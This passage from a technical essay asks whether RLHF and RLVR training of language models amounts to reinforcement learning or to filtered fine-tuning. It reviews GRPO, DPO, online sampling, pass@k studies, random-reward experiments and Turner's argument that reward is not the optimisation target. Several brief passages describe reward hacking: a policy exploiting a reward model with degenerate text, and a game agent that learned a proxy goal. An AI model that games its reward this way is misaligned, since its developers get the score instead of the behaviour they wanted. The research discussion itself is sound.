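Samineni and colleagues use the reduction to dispute DeepSeek's claim that R1's answers grew longer during training because the model learned to reflect and check its work. The update divides an answer's weight by its length, so a longer wrong answer receives a smaller penalty per token. With an advantage of −0.58, the penalty is 0.0058 per token for a 100-token answer and 0.00058 for a 1,000-token answer. On Countdown, wrong answers became much longer under both methods that trained on them, but stayed about as long as correct ones when training used only correct answers. Dividing by length is a design choice that a later variant, Dr. GRPO, removes, so we can't infer much about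 reinforcement learning in general from this effect.

These results all concern RLVR, and the reduction to filtered fine-tuning only partly carries over to RLHF. A reward model gives graded scores rather than marking answers correct or wrong, and dropping the penalty is riskier when the reward is a learned estimate. PPO also uses a value estimate to assign different credit to different tokens. The RLHF update is still a weighted sum of likelihood gradients on the model's own text, but "filtered" fine-tuning does not describe it well.

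### What the weights optimise

Let $p$ be the probability that the model answers a given question correctly. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that when rewards are 1 or 0, several popular algorithms perform gradient ascent on an increasing function $h(p)$, averaged over the questions, and that the choice of weights determines $h$.

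Rejection sampling makes the simplest example. The program samples answers until it has a fixed number of correct ones, then fine-tunes on those. With $C$ for the set of correct answers, the average update is the gradient of $\log p$:

$$\nabla_\theta \log p=\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{p}=\frac{\sum_{y\in C}\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\sum_{y\in C}\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big|\,y\in C\big]$$

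Plain REINFORCE, a policy-gradient algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992, counts each correct answer once and climbs $p$ itself. GRPO climbs $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ in the idealised case of a large group, because dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards means dividing by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Differentiating the three functions gives the weight on $\nabla p$, the direction that makes a correct answer more likely:

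| Algorithm | Function | Weight | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | $p$ | $1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rejection sampling | $\log p$ | $1/p$ | 10 | 2 | 1.11 |
| GRPO | $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ | $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | 3.33 | 2 | 3.33 |

Rejection sampling therefore gives a question the model usually gets wrong nine times the weight of one it usually gets right. GRPO gives those two questions equal weight and gives less to a question of middling difficulty. The middling question may still produce the largest change, however, because the gradient $\nabla p$ is usually small when $p$ is near 0 or 1. If training could adjust the log-odds of a correct answer directly, $\nabla p$ would be $p(1-p)$, and GRPO's weight multiplied by this gradient would be 0.3 for the hard question, 0.5 for the middling one and 0.3 for the easy one.

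On this analysis, the method that looks supervised and the one called reinforcement learning belong to the same family. Davis and Recht compare choosing between GRPO and REINFORCE to choosing between two standard loss functions in classification, which usually lead to similar classifiers. For a single question, maximizing $h(p)$ is the same problem for every increasing $h$. A flexible enough model would also reach the same optimum for any such $h$, giving all its probability to correct answers. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any other function to $p$ itself.

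The choice between maximizing $p$, the probability of a correct answer, and maximizing $\log p$ can still determine whether training makes progress. Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* using ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, because exact supervised training is possible there. They trained one image classifier with the usual supervised loss and others by sampling labels and rewarding the right ones. REINFORCE made no meaningful progress even with 1,024 samples per image. Their own method, MaxRL, used the same kind of samples but divided the update by the number of successes instead of the number of attempts, and with enough samples it closely tracked supervised training. An untrained classifier choosing among 1,000 labels has a $p$ of about 0.001, so maximizing $\log p$ makes the early gradient about a thousand times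 larger.

MaxRL also connects the two kinds of training by steps. With $N$ samples per question, its average update climbs

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k}$$

which is $p-1$ when $N=1$ and approaches $\log p$ as $N$ grows. At $p=0.1$ the weight on $\nabla p$ is 1 for one sample, 3.4 for four and 8.1 for sixteen, on the way to 10. Tajwar and colleagues consider maximum likelihood the principled goal and regard reinforcement learning as a workaround for the fact that one can't differentiate through sampled text. Davis and Recht are less sure, because $\log p$ is an ordinary likelihood only if a question has a single correct answer. The results depend on rewards of 1 or 0, so they describe RLVR. A reward model's scores do not define a single $p$ to climb.

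### DPO and training on fixed pairs

For RLHF proper, the best-known case against reinforcement learning comes from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced DPO. It starts from the best policy under the KL penalty, $\pi^*$, whose formula can be solved for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The term with $Z$ is the same for every answer to one prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry model, which uses only the difference between two rewards. Writing $\pi_\theta$ for the policy under training, the predicted probability that a labeller prefers A to B becomes

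$$P(A\succ B\mid x)=\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(A\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(B\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B\mid x)}\right)$$

DPO minimises the negative logarithm of this probability for the labellers' actual choices, as reward-model training does. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has made A four times as likely as before and B half as likely. The predicted preference for A is then σ(0.1 × log 8), or 0.55, and the loss is 0.59, down from 0.69 at the start. For the predicted preference to reach the 73% in the Moon example, training would have to multiply the odds of A against B by about 22,000.

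This procedure does not look like an agent learning by trial, because the pairs are fixed in advance, the model writes no answers during training, and the loss is the one used for ordinary classification. *Direct Preference Optimization* describes it as training "without reinforcement learning" and reports results as good as or better than those of PPO-based RLHF, with hardly any tuning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) adds that it is simpler to implement and more stable. If training with a classification loss can achieve RLHF's objective, this suggests that reinforcement learning was only an indirect way to achieve it.

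This conclusion is more radical than Samineni and colleagues' reduction. They keep the model's own samples and think the value of RL in their setting comes from sampling and filtering, whereas DPO does away with those samples. DPO is derived from the RLHF objective, so its success would show that the problem set by that objective can be solved without RL methods. The problem could still be one of maximising reward.

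### Why fresh samples help

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) list academic, industrial and open-source comparisons in which online methods, which sample fresh answers and score them with a reward model, beat training on fixed preference pairs. They find this puzzling because the reward model was trained only on those same pairs, and sampling from the language model adds no new human judgements. They prove that RLHF and DPO reach the same solutions if reward models and policies can represent the same functions and optimisation is perfect.

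To see what goes wrong in practice, they trained models of the Pythia family to summarise posts, keeping everything except the data the same. Both methods used the DPO loss. In the online version, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model trained on the original pairs ranked them, and the best and worst became a new pair. The version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference gives the percentage of summaries that GPT-4o preferred to human-written ones, averaged over three runs:

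| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| DPO on the fixed pairs | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| DPO, two passes over the pairs | 52.2 | – |
| Online DPO, starting from the SFT model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Online DPO, starting from the DPO model | 59.3 | 59.4 |

Online training outperformed offline training with the same human data and number of updates. None of these runs used a policy gradient, so the gain came from fresh samples scored by a separate reward model.

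Swamy and colleagues then tested several explanations. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the result, which suggests that the advantage does not come from fresh samples making optimisation easier. DPO is known to be worse at keeping a model near its reference on text outside the dataset, but that does not seem to explain the gap, because both versions used the same regulariser. Online training also improved on DPO when all the pairs came from one model, so the gap does not seem to depend on reward models benefiting more from varied data. They found that a separate reward model predicted held-out choices better than the reward implied by a DPO-trained policy, and was better at picking the best of several new answers. This left open why the separate reward model was better, since it and the DPO policy had started from the same checkpoint and learned from the same pairs.

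Their preferred explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so a network can learn to judge well from fewer comparisons than it would need to learn to write well. Online training learns the judge first, then searches only among policies that are best according to some simple judge, while DPO has to search among all policies. They also mention a maze, where judging the robot's route only requires checking whether it reached the charger without passing through a wall. Learning the policy directly from comparisons requires evidence about the best move on every square.

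DPO treats the policy as a reward model, but this doesn't avoid the difficulty. The policy's logits reflect the value of each next token, taking into account everything that might follow it, which is more complicated to learn than a score for finished text. A line of algebra turns these values into a policy, whereas deriving a policy from a reward requires solving a reinforcement-learning problem.

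If the explanation is right, the advantage of online training should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested two such cases. With two-word summaries, which require little planning, online training raised the win rate from 21.9% to 23.2%. They also replaced the preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words a summary shares, in order, with a hidden reference summary. A judge would have to know the hidden text, and anyone who knew it could copy it out. In this case, online training changed the score from 0.354 to 0.352.

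Both results fit the prediction but have other possible explanations. Two-word summaries leave little room for any method to improve. A reward model without access to the references may be inaccurate, and then no use of it would help. The proposed explanation also implies that the gap should close with unlimited data, but the gap stayed roughly constant as they varied the dataset size. They claim only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the alternatives, on one main task and with small models.

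If they are right, online training has an advantage because an answer takes many steps to write, even though standard RLHF can be described as a bandit problem. The difficulty they identify is working out which early tokens lead to a good finished text, and delayed reward creates much the same difficulty for the robot. Their account also borrows from classical work, in which researchers have long argued that inferring a reward from demonstrations and then optimising it can be easier than copying the demonstrated behaviour directly.

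### Which parts of PPO RLHF can do without

Training on fresh samples doesn't require PPO. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) tested which components of PPO are needed for RLHF, using learned reward models throughout. PPO was designed for agents that start with random behaviour, for which a single noisy update can do great damage. A language model that has been through pretraining and SFT already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step, so Ahmadian and colleagues expected PPO's safeguards against such updates to matter less.

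Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss in a batch on average, and removing it, if anything, slightly improved training. This gives some support to Samineni and colleagues' decision to set clipping aside, although they studied RLVR.

They then varied how much PPO relied on its value estimates. PPO can score a token using the value estimate from a few steps later, which reduces noise but introduces the estimate's errors, or using the actual final reward. Performance fell steadily as PPO relied more on the estimates. The best setting used the full reward and subtracted the learned value only as a baseline.

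The last component was the treatment of each token as a separate action. A policy gradient that did this performed no better than REINFORCE on the whole answer, with the running average of past rewards as its baseline. Ahmadian and colleagues also tested REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which samples several answers to each prompt and uses the average score of the others as each answer's baseline. If four answers score 2, 1, 1 and 0, their weights in the update are 1.33, 0, 0 and −1.33. For comparison, they included RAFT, a filtered fine-tuning method that would train only on the answer that scored 2.

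The table gives simulated win rates in per cent. GPT-4 judged the summaries against reference summaries, and the dialogue answers against those that human labellers had preferred.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four samples | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RAFT, four samples | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |
| REINFORCE, whole answer | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
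| Policy gradient, token by token | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

DPO beat PPO on both dialogue tasks, which fits the original claim for DPO. RLOO beat DPO on all three tasks, and so did RAFT with four samples. Whether a method trains on fresh samples or fixed pairs therefore seems to matter more here than whether the update is called reinforcement learning. RLOO's smaller lead over RAFT comes from using the answers that RAFT discards. When Ahmadian and colleagues added noise to the scores, RAFT's performance also fell more than RLOO's, because RAFT depends on picking the best answer.

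PPO's results may understate what it can do. On the dialogue data its answers averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 104 for DPO and about 60 for RLOO, so the run may have been badly tuned. Ahmadian and colleagues did not measure how far the methods overoptimise the reward model. Zhong and colleagues later improved PPO considerably by giving it token-level rewards, so the finding that modelling individual tokens doesn't matter applies to rewards that arrive only at the end. In an interview with the podcast TalkRL, Arash Ahmadian similarly expected the single-action treatment to fall behind in code or mathematics if a program could reward each line or equation.

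### Whether the robot is also doing supervised learning

One objection to the claim that RLHF or RLVR is "really" supervised learning is that REINFORCE, a classical reinforcement-learning algorithm from 1992, was already a weighted likelihood update on the learner's own samples. The robot's policy gradient likewise raised the log-probability of the moves in its short episode and lowered that of the moves in its long one. This could accurately be described as fine-tuning the robot on its own good and bad routes, but few people would conclude that the robot hadn't been doing reinforcement learning.

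Jiang and colleagues rewrite SFT as reinforcement learning with an unusual reward, and Samineni and colleagues rewrite GRPO as SFT with unusual data, so the algebra does not show which description is more basic. The boundary between the two is also unclear. In his interview, Ahmadian did not count RAFT as reinforcement learning in the traditional sense because it uses the reward only as a filter, but in Davis and Recht's analysis, filtering amounts to choosing a different function of $p$.

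A better sceptical argument is that RLHF leaves out many classical methods. Besides REINFORCE, classical reinforcement learning includes value functions, estimates built on later estimates, and methods for assigning credit over time. Ahmadian and colleagues found that RLHF with a single final reward works better without most of these. It is therefore a very simple kind of reinforcement learning, and experience with the more elaborate classical algorithms may not transfer to it.

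RLHF and RLVR still differ from ordinary SFT in where their samples come from. In SFT, the model can be trained on an answer it would have written once in a billion attempts, and the update immediately makes that answer more likely. A policy gradient can't reinforce an answer until the model produces it. Davis and Recht point out that if neither the model nor the engineers can supply any correct answers, no refinement of the policy gradient will help.

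## Whether training finds new behaviour or selects what pretraining supplied

A policy gradient can't reinforce an answer until the model produces it, so training depends heavily on *exploration*, or trying actions whose results are still unknown. The robot can explore by moving at random. This gets it to the charger in 27 moves on average, so even its earliest episodes contain something to learn from.

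Random play doesn't work for text, because a program that picked tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would write "It reflects sunlight" and then stop about once in 6 × 10¹⁸ attempts. The reference model in the earlier example did so about once in 17 attempts.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) conclude that current reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) makes a model's existing reasoning more likely and adds nothing fundamentally new. They see this as the key difference from classical training. Game-playing agents often start from scratch, and AlphaGo Zero surpassed human players after starting from random moves. RLVR starts from a pretrained model, and text has vastly more possible actions than Go or Atari games. They argue that the pretrained model helps by supplying sensible answers that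 can earn reward, but it also keeps samples close to what it would have written anyway, and most departures are nonsense that earns no reward.

### What a model can do in 256 attempts

Yue and colleagues measured this with *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^k$.

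Suppose a model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, it solves A in 80% of attempts and B never. Its average success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) has risen from 6% to 40%, but the share of problems it solves at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) has fallen from nearly 100% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The table shows the results of training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, as percentages of 821 held-out competition problems.

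| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On another benchmark, Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, a base model solved 23 with enough attempts, while its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. When Yue and colleagues read the base model's answers to the 25 hardest school problems it had solved, they found a correct derivation for 24. SFT on long solutions by DeepSeek R1 did raise the whole pass@k curve.

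Their tables give weaker evidence of the decline after short training. After 150 steps, three of the six algorithms they compared scored slightly above the base model at k = 256 on the problems in the table, and all six did on MATH-500, though each difference amounts to a few problems. The fall after 450 steps, about 43 problems, is stronger evidence.

Whether an ability counts as new also depends on *k*. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts will usually fail it at pass@256. Training that raised its success rate to one in two would look like a new ability at k = 256 and like selection at k = 100,000. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines the boundary with unlimited attempts. But a language model gives every token some probability, so almost every problem lies within that boundary from the start, unless the sampling program cuts off unlikely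 tokens. A claim that training added an ability therefore needs a stated k, and Yue and colleagues chose values that developers could afford to run.

The robot's training also looks like selection on this measure. Four random moves follow a shortest path to the charger 2.3% of the time, so the untrained robot has a pass@256 of 99.8%. AlphaGo Zero is different because no feasible number of random games would have contained its best play. It reached that play in stages, with each improvement making further good moves likely enough to try. However, the original AlphaGo began by imitating human games, so language models aren't the only systems to start from a good policy.

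### Rewards decided by a coin toss

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) seemed to show how much training can draw on what is already in the model. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO but rewarded its answers at random, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers added 29.1 points, and rewarding selected wrong answers added 24.1.

A random reward carries no information about which answers are right, so the gain must have come from the model and the algorithm. Shao and colleagues traced much of it to the model's habit of writing Python code as it reasons, although nothing runs the code. Before training, 65% of the model's answers contained code, and these were right 61% of the time, compared with 28% for answers without code. After training on random rewards, up to 96% contained code. Making each answer begin with a sentence announcing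 a Python solution raised accuracy by 15 points without any training.

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so random rewards should raise each answer's probability as often as they lower it. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping upsets this balance. Suppose clipping removes the incentive to raise a token's probability once it has grown by 20%. A token with a probability of 0.1 reaches that limit at 0.12, but a token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach it, because the limit would be 1.08. Training then tends to favour what the model already writes. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, accuracy rose in some runs and fell in others, apparently by chance.

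*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on faulty checks, reports that the explanation is still unsettled. One rival explanation is that the test problems were in the model's training data. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that such training makes the model retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. Another rival explanation is that the clipping effect is too small to matter and that strong models of other families also improve. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the outputs are.

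Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model trained to improve its reasoning should at least outperform the original model with better prompting.

Random rewards generally failed to help Llama and OLMo models, and made some worse. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models, the substitutes for correct rewards changed Qwen's accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points, while correct rewards had a clear advantage. Under correct rewards, code use also rose at first, then fell as the model got better at reasoning in plain language, which suggests that it was learning something more. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues warn that large gains on Qwen models need not reflect real improvements. A higher test score therefore can't establish that a model learned from its reward, but the failure of random rewards elsewhere isn't evidence that models don't learn from correct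 ones.

### Longer training and harder problems

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains why ordinary RLVR has trouble with problems that a model can't yet solve. If all eight answers in a GRPO group are wrong, every reward is 0, and so is the average. Every advantage is then 0, and the problem contributes nothing to the update. This happens to 43% of groups when the model solves a problem one time in ten, and to 99% when it solves it one time in a thousand.

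They addressed this by using a stronger model as a teacher. In each of three rounds, they found the problems at the edge of the model's ability, fine-tuned the model on the teacher's solutions to about 20 of them, and then ran GRPO. Across five starting models, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the base, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The first new solutions came from the teacher, so the result fits Yue and colleagues' view that new reasoning has to come from outside the model, although RL then made that reasoning more reliable.

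Another proposal is to train for longer, and the best-known example is ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) presents the argument that, with unfamiliar tasks and enough time, RL can find and reinforce new solutions. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) reconciles this with the decline in pass@k by dividing training into two stages. Early training exploits answers that already work and may narrow the model's range, while prolonged training explores more and can widen it. Yue and colleagues saw only decline over 450 steps, but they left open whether much larger training runs would surpass the base model.

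Averages may also hide some progress. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training. The model began to solve some problems it had previously failed in all 256 attempts, but it stopped solving a larger number of others, so total pass@256 fell. Restricting updates to problems with no correct answers among eight samples raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) likewise finds that learning hard problems widens the range of problems the model can solve but makes it forget easier ones.

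That paper also finds that the model's internal representations stay largely unchanged during RLVR. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) finds a similar regularity in the weights, which move in nearly a straight line, and takes this as evidence that RLVR brings out existing behaviour. This inference seems weak, because a small or regular change in the weights can still alter behaviour considerably.

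The clearest improvement from a zero success rate was on mazes. In *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025), a model that reads images solved no mazes of at least five steps and two turns, even in 512 attempts. After RLVR, it solved about 10% of two-turn mazes. Its training set also contained easier mazes, and what it learned from them probably helped with the harder ones. If so, it progressed in stages, as AlphaGo Zero did, but on a much smaller scale.

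### How the starting model limits the result

The *coverage principle*, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, states the dependence on the starting model more exactly. Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues (2026), in *TailSFT*, use this measure:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi_D\,\|\,\pi)=\Pr_{x\sim\mu,\;y\sim\pi_D(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi_D(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\right]$$

$\mu$ is the distribution of prompts, $\pi_D$ is the source of the example answers and $\pi$ is the model before RL. The formula gives the share of example answers that the model produces at least $N$ times less often than the source does, so a lower value means better coverage. Suppose the source gives a certain answer half the time and the model gives it once in 200 attempts. The ratio is 100, so the answer counts as missing at $N = 10$ but not at $N = 1{,}000$. $N$ corresponds roughly to the number of samples that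 developers can practically draw.

Ordinary SFT can fit the examples well on average and still have poor coverage, because it keeps raising the probability of answers the model already gives readily. Malladi and colleagues skipped the examples whose loss had fallen most since the start of SFT. With OLMo-3 7B, this raised pass@16 by up to 16.8 points on coding tasks. After the same GRPO training, pass@1 was up to 3.9 points higher than with ordinary SFT.

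In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) directly controlled which strategies a small Qwen model had before RLVR. They gave it arithmetic problems in an unfamiliar notation. Some problems supplied a starting number and asked for the result, and others did the reverse. SFT used problems with two to five steps to teach the model to work forwards, backwards or either way at random. RLVR then used problems with six to nine steps.

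Models that knew only the forward method levelled off at about 60%, and those that knew only the backward method at about 50%. Models that knew both passed 95%, mostly because RL taught them which method suited which problem. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new method emerge, but RL improved the old methods on longer problems. The models therefore learned to solve new problems without acquiring new strategies, so whether RL "added" anything here depends on whether solving new problems with old strategies counts.

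### One sentence and one problem

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues varied both the starting probability and the reward in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (August 2026). The paper comes mainly from the University of Washington, and its co-authors include Natasha Jaques, whose earlier work supplied the KL penalty.

In their simplest task, the model had to produce one film quotation, which compares life to a box of chocolates. They used four unmodified Qwen models, versions they had trained with SFT to produce the quotation more often, and versions they had trained to avoid it. The sparse reward was 0 unless the model gave the exact quotation. The dense reward gave partial credit based on how many single-character edits would correct the answer. If the target were "box of chocolates", "bag of chocolates" would need two edits in 17 characters and score 0.88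 instead of 0.

| Unmodified model | Before RL | After RL, sparse reward | After RL, dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | over 98% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The rows compare different models, so size or architecture could explain some of the differences. Comparisons between versions of the same model are more convincing. After SFT raised Qwen3-1.7B's probability of producing the quotation to 14%, training with the sparse reward raised it to 98.7%. The same two steps took Qwen3-8B to 42.8% and then to 100%. The versions trained to avoid the quotation stayed at zero under both rewards.

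The second task, from AIME 2025, was to count the pairs of integers between −100 and 100 that satisfy $12x^2-xy-6y^2=0$. The left side factors into $(4x-3y)(3x+2y)$. One factor gives 51 pairs and the other 67, but both include (0, 0), so the answer is 117. For the dense reward, another language model checked each solution for five milestones, such as finding the two lines and removing the duplicate. Later milestones received more reward. An answer of 118, which counts (0, 0) twice, received 0.6, and the correct answer received 1. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered correctly.

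| Starting version | Before RL | After RL, sparse reward | After RL, dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the correct answer | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Unmodified | 3.92% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Trained to avoid the answer | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Starting probability doesn't fully explain the results, because the sparse reward took one model from 3.52% to 99.9% on the quotation but left another at 10.2% on the equation, even though the second started slightly higher. The dense reward clearly helped on the equation, and Clay and colleagues report that the model combined partial steps into valid solutions that differed from the one used in SFT. The version trained to avoid the answer also increased its average dense reward, to about 0.6. This is exactly the reward for reaching 118, so the model may have converged on that near miss.

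Clay and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that the limits Yue and colleagues found come from sparse rewards rather than from RL itself. A model that solves a problem in 3.92% of attempts has a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts, and one that produces the quotation 0.48% of the time has a 71% chance of producing it at least once in 256. By Yue and colleagues' measure, pass@k, both abilities were therefore already present before training. Where the models never produced the target beforehand, the dense reward failed too. But it did allow training to succeed where the sparse reward had nearly stalled, which matters more in practice than whether the ability was strictly new.

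These conditions were also unusually favourable for a dense reward, because there was only one sentence and one problem, and the people who wrote the scoring scheme knew the answer. A developer who could write such an accurate scoring scheme for every problem would have little need for a model to solve them.

Clay and colleagues also repeated the random-reward experiment with different prompts. With 100 mathematics prompts, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved, as Shao and colleagues had found. With 10,000 varied chat prompts, it barely changed on one mathematics benchmark and got worse on another. OLMo 3's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 86% to about 32% with the mathematics prompts, while its general knowledge and instruction-following suffered little. With the chat prompts, all three collapsed. Random rewards therefore helped only when the prompts were narrow and the model already tended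 towards correct answers. The two sets of prompts differed in size as well as variety, so frequent repetition of the same prompts may be part of the cause.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gives further evidence that the prompt matters. It trained an OLMo 2 model with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem.

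### Old explanations for a new starting point

Clay and colleagues list ways language-model training differs from classical RL. Language models start with strong prior knowledge, a penalty keeps them close to it, and a long conversation can involve more than 10,000 actions, compared with 250 to 3,000 in earlier successes such as Go and StarCraft. The researchers still explain their results with two concepts from classical RL, exploration and reward shaping.

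Clay et al. and Yue et al. largely agree about what happens when reward is sparse. Yue et al. emphasise the pretrained model because it determines which answers training can find. Clay et al. see a familiar exploration problem with an unusual starting policy. The classical reading seems better supported, since agents that start from scratch face the same difficulty, as in the racing game Enduro. Training still has to find the rewarded behaviours, although pretraining changes which ones are easy to find.

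### What this implies for RLHF

These language-model experiments all used automatic checks, random rewards or hand-built scores, so we can only infer what they imply for RLHF. Like RLVR, RLHF cannot reinforce a good answer that the model never writes. But a reward model gives graded scores. Two wrong explanations of the Moon's phases will rarely tie, so even when every answer in a group is bad, training can still push the policy towards the higher-scoring ones. In this respect RLHF resembles Clay and colleagues' dense reward more than their sparse one, and it should more easily move the policy in stages towards answers that were rare at first.

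The KL penalty needn't prevent RLHF from finding new behaviour. With β = 0.1, if one answer scores 1.5 points more than another, the optimal policy can multiply its relative odds by e¹⁵, or about three million. Inaccurate scores are a more serious obstacle. Clay and colleagues knew the right sentence and the right derivation, whereas a reward model is least reliable on text unlike its training data, which is where new behaviour would appear. RLHF may therefore find new behaviour that nobody wants, such as Karpathy's "the the the the", which a fluent model would hardly ever write before RLHF.

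Training on learned preferences can produce useful new behaviour if people keep judging that behaviour, as they did when a simulated robot learned to do backflips. In standard RLHF, the reward model is frozen while the language model trains, so labellers can't correct how it scores an unfamiliar kind of answer until the next cycle.

Some results from RLHF proper look like selection of existing behaviour. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the Llama model left some factual questions unanswered before RLHF and almost all of them afterwards, so training greatly amplified a behaviour it already had. Clay and colleagues also cite Ren and Sutherland's finding that DPO tends to concentrate probability on answers that were already likely. But DPO trains on fixed pairs and does no exploration, so this finding is weak evidence about RLHF with fresh samples.

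Clay and colleagues' design could test RLHF directly with few changes. Researchers would choose a behaviour that labellers like, such as explaining the Moon's phases through a dialogue, and use SFT to set how often the model shows it, from one answer in ten to one in a million. They would then train a reward model on human comparisons, run RLHF from each starting point, and measure how rare the behaviour can be before training fails to find it. Repeating the runs with new comparisons added during training would show whether training failed because of insufficient exploration or an outdated reward model.

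## Whether the trained model seeks reward

A policy gradient reinforces whatever behaviour earned a high score, and the same behaviour can come from different motives. A model that explains the Moon's phases correctly may be aiming at a correct explanation or a high rating, or it may have nothing that should be called an aim. The training algorithm receives the same answer and score in each case. The claim that training maximises reward describes how the policy changes over many updates and leaves open what the finished policy pursues.

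### Turner's argument

Alex Turner, who wrote his doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reinforcement learning probably won't produce agents whose main aim is reward. He calls such an agent a reward optimiser, meaning that it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward. A person like this would skip the pizza if they could get the brain's response to eating it some other way.

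Turner argues that in a policy gradient update, reward only scales the change to the network, and the network need not represent reward at all. Suppose a person trains a robot to tidy up by pressing a button each time it drops rubbish into a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the drop, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The robot may later work out that the button causes these changes, but that gives it no obvious reason to press the button itself, because wanting the button pressed played no part in its earlier successes.

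Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that seek it, because training selects just as strongly for everything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room, training equally favours seeking reward, the goal and red things. Evolution likewise selected people for passing on their genes, but few people make that their aim.

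Some classical algorithms are proven to find the best policy. Value iteration, for example, repeatedly updates the value of each state from the values of its neighbours, so a large reward anywhere eventually affects the policy everywhere. Turner objects that such proofs assume an agent that has taken every possibility into account. A real robot that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. A drug on the other side of the world might be extremely rewarding, but that doesn't make someone who has never tried it travel there.

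Nothing in this argument is specific to language. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting it to model-free policy gradients, which adjust a policy without using a model of the environment to plan, and he named PPO and REINFORCE as examples. Researchers have trained robots and game-playing agents with both, so his argument also counts against the usual picture of the classical agent as a reward seeker. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall an agent that earned reward for collecting a coin in a video game but learned instead to run to the right, which had gone along with reward in training. On Turner's view, an RLHF-trained model and a classical agent may well be alike in that neither seeks reward by default.

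### Small errors in human feedback

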